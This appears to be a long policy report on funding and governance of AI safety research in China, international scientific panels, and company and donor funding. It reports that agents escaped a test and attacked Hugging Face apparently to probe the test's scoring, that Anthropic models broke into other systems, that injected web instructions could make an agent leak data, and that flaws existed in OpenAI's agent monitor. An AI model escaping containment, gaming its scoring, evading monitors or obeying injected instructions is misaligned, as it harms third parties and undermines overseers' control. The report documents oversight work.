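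How much the state spends on this safety work is unclear, because the institutions pay for it out of much larger budgets. ChinaTalk points out that safety competes for resources with the institutions' other work. State support for developing AI is easier to see. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups and laboratories that local governments have set up from Shanghai to Shenzhen.

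University researchers can apply to the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research. Its priorities do not always favour safety. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call for projects that use AI in other sciences, including fusion energy and biomanufacturing, with fairly modest individual grants. Scientists who want larger sums can apply to a national programme on next-generation AI. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* states that the foundation and the programme jointly limit how many projects a scientist can lead. A professor who already leads a big project on capabilities may therefore have little room to add one on safety.

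Companies pay for some research too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, promised to set up dedicated safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. ByteDance has since created a safety department, and Ant Group has worked with Tsinghua University on a method for securing AI agents.

### CnAISDA, an institute without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to AISI. It appeared in February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Until then, China had no clear representative at meetings of national safety institutes.

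Unlike AISI, CnAISDA has no budget or staff of its own. It connects people who already work at Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and other institutions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association". Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (June 2025) that the association existed mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. They saw few signs that it would test models itself, although several of its members do. The arrangement also meant that the government did not have to choose one institution to lead the field. One member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI safety and may be there to speak for industrial development.

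The association's influence depends on its people, who include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Its leaders say the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the association's formal relationship with the government is unclear. A foreign institute that reaches an agreement with CnAISDA may therefore not know whether any Chinese ministry will act on it.

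In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The plenary gave the subject official prominence at China's main AI event and cost far less than a new laboratory, but it did not add to China's capacity to test models.

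### Why there is so little private money

China has enough private wealth to support independent safety research, but the rules for charities and the habits of donors are obstacles. ChinaTalk cites a Forbes count of 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion. The strict estimate of worldwide charitable funding for AI safety in 2025 is $220 million, or 0.01 per cent of that wealth.

Two laws that China passed in 2016 shape what donors can do. The Charity Law, in force since September 2016, clarified how charities could register and raise funds, and required them to disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The government wanted private money for services such as schools and poverty relief, but did not want charities to become an independent political force. In 2023 legislators added a statement that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, according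 to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

The Overseas NGO Law, which took effect in January 2017 (ChinaFile, *How are NGOs in China Faring under the New Law?*, 2017), requires a foreign non-profit either to register an office in China or to carry out temporary projects through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. The public security authorities oversee the system. An American foundation therefore cannot send a grant directly to a researcher in Beijing, as it could to one in Berlin.

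According to research by Shawn Shieh cited by ChinaTalk, many Chinese non-profits went from receiving 80–90% of their money from abroad to receiving 80–90% of it from Chinese sources within a few years of the law.

Chinese donors give much less than American ones, and most Chinese donations come from companies. The figures below are from ChinaTalk. Its breakdown of Chinese donations matches the estimates in *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data company Yishan Data, as EconoTimes reports them.

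| Donations in 2023 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About $21 billion (151 billion yuan) | $557 billion |
| From companies | 77% | 7% |
| From individuals | 22% | 67% |
| From foundations | No separate figure | 19% |

Americans gave about 27 times as much to charity as Chinese people did in total, and more than 100 times as much per person because the US has far fewer people. Scandals have made many Chinese people reluctant to give to large charities.

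Scientific research received about 10% of Chinese donations in 2023, compared with 37% for health and 25% for education. This came to 14.6 billion yuan, or roughly $2 billion, but the figures do not show how much of it, if any, went to AI safety. One per cent of that sum would have been about $20 million, about as much as the Alignment Project had at its launch.

Corporate donors are unlikely to fund a new and politically sensitive field. A company can please its customers and local officials by giving to a hospital, but it gains little by paying for research that might embarrass another Chinese company or support calls for stricter regulation. Wealthy individuals have more freedom to support an unfamiliar cause, but 70% of China's biggest philanthropists gave to education.

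The filing system has created another source of private money. Small vendors on the shopping site Taobao sell help with the tests that regulators require, and larger firms offer safety testing as a full business. This work supports some specialists, but customers pay for the help they need to pass official checks, so vendors have little reason to study dangers that no regulator has asked about.

### How much safety research China publishes

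Concordia AI counts Chinese papers on "frontier" safety, meaning the risks of the most advanced models. Its annual reports show rapid growth.

| Concordia AI's report | Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| 2025 | One year, to about mid-2025 | Average rose from 11 to 26 |
| 2026 | June 2025 | About 36 |
| 2026 | April 2026 | 57 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the first two give averages and the last two give single months, which can be unusually high or low. The 2025 report also gives a lower starting figure than Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), perhaps because it covers a different period. Even so, output has probably at least tripled in two years. Concordia AI's totals do not show what share of all Chinese AI papers deals with safety, so part of the rise may reflect the general growth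 of AI research.

The number of leading research groups grew more slowly, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. Twenty of the 28 are at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

By 2025 Chinese researchers were regularly publishing on how to detect deception by models, interpret their internal workings and align systems more capable than people. These had been minor subjects in China a year earlier, and they are close to what researchers study in Britain and the United States.

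The number of papers is a poor measure of funding or jobs. A doctoral student can publish a good paper on a small stipend and then leave the field because nobody will hire her to continue. Nick Corvino, who wrote ChinaTalk's essay, met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but he found few positions for them outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of official bodies.

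### How standards turn research into duties

China has no general AI law, and its regulators rely heavily on technical standards. In the first half of 2025, China issued as many national AI standards as in the previous three years. Most national standards are formally voluntary, but they become hard to avoid when a regulator uses them to judge a company's filing, as happened with the 31 categories of risk in a 2024 TC260 document.

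The process can move quickly, as it did with OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. On 5 February 2026, the industry ministry warned about some versions through its database of software flaws, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In March, the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. Researchers at CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw and published a fix, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing and using the software safely.

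TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety on 20 March and listed agents among its priorities two weeks later. It also published a 90-page study that described 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. The three-ministry policy followed in May. By September, about seven months after the first warning, officials had begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world.

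Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new working group, and one of its vice-chairs comes from CAICT. Findings can therefore reach the people who write standards without a long public consultation. But Zhou's laboratory also builds models, so he helps write rules that will apply to its products.

The process has been much slower for dangers that come from a model's abilities rather than from a particular product. In September 2026 TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In it, TC260 warned of models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or break out of test environments, and asked developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer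 AI services to the public, although regulators can inspect how those companies trained the underlying model.

Few Chinese developers publish safety tests voluntarily. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results at or before launch. None of the companies had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers.

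### Fast rules and unapproved questions

This evidence may suggest that state direction turns research into rules quickly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, partly supports this reading in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He says companies spend most of their compliance effort on political and social content, but that the system they built for it could handle new threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Regulators have also shown they will accept delays. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while officials worked out the first approvals.

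Corvino favours the other reading, that a state-led system leaves little room for questions the government has not yet approved. An American researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any leading company thinks important. In China the same researcher would usually need a post at a university or official institution, where senior people set the priorities.

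CAICT's record supports Corvino's view. In a November 2025 report, it accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. It has usually published results without naming the models, so a Chinese company can do badly without its customers finding out.

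However, university researchers in China were already testing models for a tendency to seek power in the spring of 2024, before TC260 published its first safety framework later that year. The state tolerates such research and sometimes adopts its conclusions. Concordia AI also runs its own platform for monitoring the risks of leading models, so independent evaluation is possible in China, though it is rare.

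Corvino's argument is therefore stronger on jobs and money than on the choice of topics. A professor can raise a new question in a paper, but a team that needs several years of salaries and a lot of computing power will probably have to convince an official body first. Researchers who recommend slowing down are likely to have the most trouble getting support. Kendra Schaefer, a policy analyst interviewed in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

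The government could fund a wider range of safety research without changing the charity laws by having the National Natural Science Foundation offer regular open grants. Researchers would then no longer have to wait for a ministry to recognise a danger before studying it at scale.

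## The International AI Safety Report and the EU scientific panel: scientists advising governments

The International AI Safety Report surveys research on what large models can do, what harm they could cause and how to limit it. More than 100 experts contribute to it, with administrative support from AISI. It doesn't fund new experiments or make policy recommendations. An EU panel of 60 scientists works more closely with government. It advises the office that enforces the AI Act on large models, and it can formally warn that office about a dangerous model.

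### Who controls the text

The report originated at the international summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

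Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. The secretariat recruits writers and advises him on whom to appoint, but cannot overrule him.

Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which each country nominates one person. Panel members comment on drafts, and Bengio and the secretariat try to get them to agree. If members still disagree, Bengio decides. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix, but no government can delete a sentence. The British government wrote these rules for the first report, but the second seems to have followed the same approach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the panel gives only technical feedback.

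The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was one model for the British rules, but it gives governments much more power. Governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute it later. Bengio's team can write faster and more bluntly, but governments can ignore its reports more easily.

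Many panel members are officials. In July 2025 they included Canada's chief science adviser and an adviser from the EU's AI Office, although Japan nominated an executive from Sony, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. The United States had nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department, but it is not among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition. Its absence weakens the report's standing in the United States, where most frontier developers are based, although American academics helped to write it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it.

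The British government also commissioned the second edition, and AISI houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The credits list nine secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec that Bengio advises. If all 14 worked on the report full time and each cost £100,000 a year, the secretariat would cost £1.4 million a year, a little over 2% of AISI's planned annual budget. This estimate excludes the time of the writers, most of whom have posts at universities or research organisations.

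The arrangement creates some conflicts of interest. AISI supports a report that reviews its own field, and its Alignment Project funds LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the findings, but a secretariat funded by several countries would be easier to defend.

### Where the evidence is thin

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and co-authors, describes an "evidence dilemma": large models improve faster than evidence about their effects arrives. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may act too late to prevent harm.

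The quality of the evidence varies by risk. The table summarises what Bengio and colleagues concluded about five of them, based on work published before December 2025.

| Risk | Better established | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other crime using AI-generated content | Many documented cases | How common and how serious it is |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as much as human-written text | How much the use of AI for manipulation will grow outside the laboratory |
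| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to states use large models | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop someone who has the instructions |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment so far, but signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations | How large the later effects will be |

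Money could fill some of these gaps fairly easily. A government can pay for surveys and better police records to find out how common AI-enabled fraud is. The question about weapons is harder to answer, because participants in a realistic experiment might learn something dangerous.

The most troublesome gap is that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Funders need to support research on how to test a model that may recognise the test, because more tests of the same kind will not solve this problem. The Alignment Project's grant to the ELLIS Institute pays for such research.

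Researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and controlled experiments to study dangers that may come only with future models. The 2026 edition therefore includes forecasts, and scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that range from stagnation to faster progress by 2030. These help governments plan for several outcomes but are not evidence that any one of them will happen.

### Has the report changed any decisions?

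The report's circulation is easy to document. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian Department of Industry has put the second edition on its website, and its page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists the Australian contributors. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords, and the organisers of India's AI summit in February 2026 planned to showcase the report.

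None of this shows that the report led a government to make a decision it would not otherwise have made. The report cannot explain what the European Parliament voted for when it passed the AI Act in March 2024, because even the interim version appeared two months later.

The security incidents of summer 2026 are a simpler explanation for AISI's budget increase that October than the report's second edition, which came out eight months before the increase. Even a reference to the report in the Budget documents would be weak evidence of its influence, because officials often look for supporting evidence after they have chosen a policy. Better evidence would be a new grant programme for a research gap described in the report, along with internal papers showing that officials got the idea there.

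The report may have more effect through the people who work on it. At least ten members of the EU's scientific panel wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 edition, judging by the names in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. They include Bengio and Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter. The AI Office therefore probably hears much of the same advice, although it might have heard it anyway, since the report and the panel both draw on a small field.

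### How the EU chooses and pays its scientists

The AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Applications opened in June 2025, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026.

The Commission must appoint one to three people from each of the 27 EU countries and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable candidates apply. One person from each country fills half of the seats. People from these 30 countries must also hold at least 48 seats in total, which leaves no more than 12 for people from other countries.

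In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, blamed the member states for these quotas. He doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the panel to include people who had tested such models from outside the companies. The Commission appointed some, including Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

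Members of the EU scientific panel must be independent of AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excluded anyone who works for or has a contract with a company that provides AI systems. Applicants also had to declare current investments, as well as research support and consultancy from the past five years. Applied strictly, the rule on contracts would exclude some of the people with the most relevant experience, because outside evaluators often need an agreement with a developer before they can test an unreleased model.

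Members receive no salary. The Commission pays them only for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office has requested, and otherwise covers their travel. Members can also prepare a warning on their own initiative, but the regulation does not provide for paying them for this. A member who suspects that a model is dangerous must therefore gather the evidence in her own time and then persuade 30 colleagues. Paying a modest fee for this work would cost the Commission very little.

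### What the panel can make the regulator do

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or if it believes that a model belongs in the Act's category of models with "systemic risk". Developers of models in this category have extra duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert can therefore bring a model into the category if it used less computing power but is just as capable.

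| Action | Support needed on a panel of 60 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Issue an alert about a model | 31 members | The AI Office closes the alert or uses its powers to request information, test the model or ask for safety measures |
| Ask for a company's documents | 20 members, and only for an assigned task | The AI Office can refuse; if it agrees, only the members working on the task see the documents |
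| Hold a hearing with outsiders | Three members, who ask the Chair | The secretariat can organise the hearing and must publish its conclusions |

The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert or a request for documents, and it makes the final decision on both. The two weeks start only when the file is complete, so the office can push back the deadline by asking for more information.

Even so, these scientists are closer to enforcement than AISI's testers, who depend on the companies' goodwill. The AI Office gained its powers over large models on 2 August 2026. A company with inadequate safeguards can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million.

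The panel has begun by helping the AI Office question AI companies. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company changed afterwards.

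The Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply to the testing itself but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the companies successfully challenge the official's reading, the panel could still warn about a model before its release, but the AI Office might not be able to act on the warning.

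### Research that the Commission pays for

The panel gives advice and has no research budget of its own. The AI Office can hire contractors to develop new tests and risk models. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help on AI safety, under contracts with a total advertised value of about €9 million. That total is not a yearly budget, but it equals roughly an eighth of AISI's planned budget for 2026/27. The contracts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider effects on society, along with software for testing AI agents. The panel has since chosen nearly the same subjects for its first work, so it should be able to use what the contractors produce.

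The Commission funds more exploratory research through grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. One recipient is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies. Much of its work concerns the reliability and security of AI in general, so only part of it concerns large models.

### Singapore and the United Nations

The Singapore Consensus addresses what researchers should study next. Scientists from several countries drew it up at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, starting from the first International AI Safety Report, and published it in May. They divided safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The document provided no funding, but a funder could use it to write a call for proposals. Research on control after release has become more urgent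 since the escapes of 2026.

The United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among its members on technology. The panel is to publish annual reports and shorter briefs. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas, including education, human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The wider scope gives countries without frontier developers more reason to take part, but it leaves less room to cover the problems of the most advanced models.

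### Are the scientists too slow?

The second International AI Safety Report was out of date within months. It appeared before Anthropic revealed how good Mythos was at finding software flaws. According to the report, current systems lacked the abilities needed for a true loss of control, in which nobody would have a clear way to regain it. That may still be correct, because OpenAI did contain its agents after they attacked Hugging Face in July. But a minister who read the report in February would hardly have expected such an attack.

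The authors have accepted this criticism. They wrote in an opinion article that the field moves too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). They published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, the second on technical safeguards and risk management. Updates every few months suit the field better than a 220-page report, but they take more time from researchers who could be running experiments.

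The Commission adopted the EU panel's rules in March 2025 but appointed no members for nearly 15 months, and the members first met in person in November 2026. They can now respond much faster than a team writing an annual report, because they can send an alert without waiting for a publication date.

### Do they depend too much on the companies?

Scientists who review published work can use only what others choose to publish. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have reasons to withhold important information. Bengio and colleagues also draw some of their evidence on cyberattacks from security analyses by AI companies, which decide what to look for and what to release.

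The EU demands the information by law. The AI Office has sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, and developers have to report serious incidents without being asked. This should produce much better evidence than voluntary disclosure, but the early results are mixed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledged companies had filed reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

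Companies can't report information they don't have, so besides imposing a legal duty to report, regulators would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice an escape. Regulators also need people to read the reports. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

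### Which risks deserve attention?

The 2026 report is narrower than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. The reasoning was that careful analysis is most useful where least is known, and that bodies such as the UN panel could cover the rest. Someone mainly worried about discrimination by today's systems might object that governments have limited attention, and that a prominent report directs it towards less certain dangers.

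Even Bengio, the report's chair, thinks some risks get too little attention. Speaking for himself, he told Transformer that he worries about companies using AI to build monopolies and politicians using it to hold on to power. The 2026 edition has sections on jobs and human autonomy, but none devoted to these risks.

Another objection is that the same scientists serve on several advisory bodies. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Zhang Yaqin also co-wrote the proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, and Hinton and Zhang are both senior advisers on the report's 2026 edition. A reader who suspects these scientists overstate the danger will not be reassured when the three bodies reach similar conclusions.

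The report's contributors are more varied than this suggests. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread through society. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that its contributors disagreed on several questions, some of them major. The EU also appointed its panel through open applications, and at most three members can come from any one of the 30 European countries. The quotas that Zenner criticised therefore have at least the benefit of bringing in people from outside the few institutions that dominate the field.

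## AI companies and donors as funders of outside safety research

AI companies support outside safety researchers with cash, free use of their models, and access to unreleased systems and the people who build them. Charitable donors give much more cash than the companies do. They fund several of the organisations that now investigate frontier developers, including one that helped study why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But much of the money that donors expect to give in future depends on the value of those developers.

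### Company grants and credits

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in "fast grants" for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, helped to fund them. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applications closed in February 2024. In May OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had launched the scheme and was the group at the company most likely to use the results.

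In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies and several donors. One of the fund's grants went to FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the fund as one of five main supporters behind the 2025 commitments, which FAR.AI planned to use to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. FAR.AI did not report how much each funder committed, but the fund's original $10 million would have covered only about a third of the total even if FAR.AI had received all of it.

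Some companies offer credits instead. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, the start-up's service for retraining models. The grants are for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Because a criminal can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, one suggested project is to find safeguards that survive retraining. Another is to learn when training on one narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. Both projects require retraining models many times, and the credits cover that cost. Thinking Machines releases open-weight models itself and would benefit from evidence that they can be made safe, though it also said that negative results would be useful.

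### How much the main donors give

The table combines the donors' own announcements with outside estimates from the summer of 2026. It covers grants related to AI safety.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | About $1 billion expected | 2025: 226 grants published by two of its funds; 2026: outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million expected | 2025: a staff member's figure; 2026: first half of the year, doubled |
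| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million expected | Outside estimate; the foundation had announced $130 million by the summer |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20–40 million planned | 2025: outside estimate; 2026: the fund's announcement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million expected | 2025: an announced programme of 27 grants; 2026: outside estimate |

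The 2025 figures are more reliable than those for 2026, but they are still inexact. Coefficient Giving's $400 million excludes unpublished grants and includes a fund that also supports work on other global catastrophes. Longview mainly advises other donors, so some of its money may also appear in their totals.

The 2026 estimate for Longview comes from a running total on its website, which rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million, but this would be far too high if the increase included one large gift early in the year. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include life sciences. The $250 million is a guess at the share for AI.

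Coefficient Giving accounted for about four fifths of what these five gave in 2025. Most of its money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It sometimes invites applications, as it did in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, but its staff find most projects themselves.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants. If they directed the roughly $500 million in the table for 2025, each was responsible for an average of $8–17 million. Hazell says they also recruit founders, design new projects and start valuable organisations that would not otherwise exist, although he is judging his own profession. With so few grantmakers, a researcher whose idea they dislike has few other places to apply.

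### From a donor's grant to the Hugging Face investigation

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan reported in September 2026. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it brought in Redwood and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

Redwood provided one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and METR provided two. OpenAI first gave them two days at its offices and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Six days of three people's time cost very little. Coefficient Giving contributed more by supporting an organisation whose staff already knew how to study misbehaving agents.

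METR's August report on the attack gave the public a much fuller account of the agents' behaviour. The roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Stronger containment might prevent another escape, but it would not change whatever in the agents' training gave them a reason to attack the scoring system.

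The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The conclusion about motives is therefore less certain than it would be if people had read the full record. He also said researchers lack good methods for overseeing many agents that work together, a gap funders could try to fill.

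Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

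These fixes are the clearest change the outside work led to at OpenAI. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring, so it might have found some of the flaws later anyway. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaws were. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. METR and Redwood had agreed not to reveal anything it removed.

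OpenAI's relations with outside investigators then got worse. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, future investigators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

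The investigation also covered only a small part of the problem. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and alleged that 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What Anthropic promised in September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These "embedded evaluators" would follow a model's development, whereas most outside testers get only a short time with a nearly finished model.

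Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed standards for access, publication or payment.

Its first choice was Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. This is what they expect to spend themselves, so it should not be counted as grants to outside researchers.

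Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose other business if it published something damaging to Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have significant other business.

Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would remove the fee, but the non-profits would still depend on the company in other ways. METR, for example, takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access and free model use from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Most of the evaluations it lists since 2023 were partnerships with the developer. It tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen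 without the companies' involvement, but it could hardly have done the same with an unreleased American model.

Some outside scrutiny was under way within weeks of the promise. By early October METR was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. Later that month it questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

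### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
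| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One training run; a broader test of monitoring still to be agreed |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help to correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

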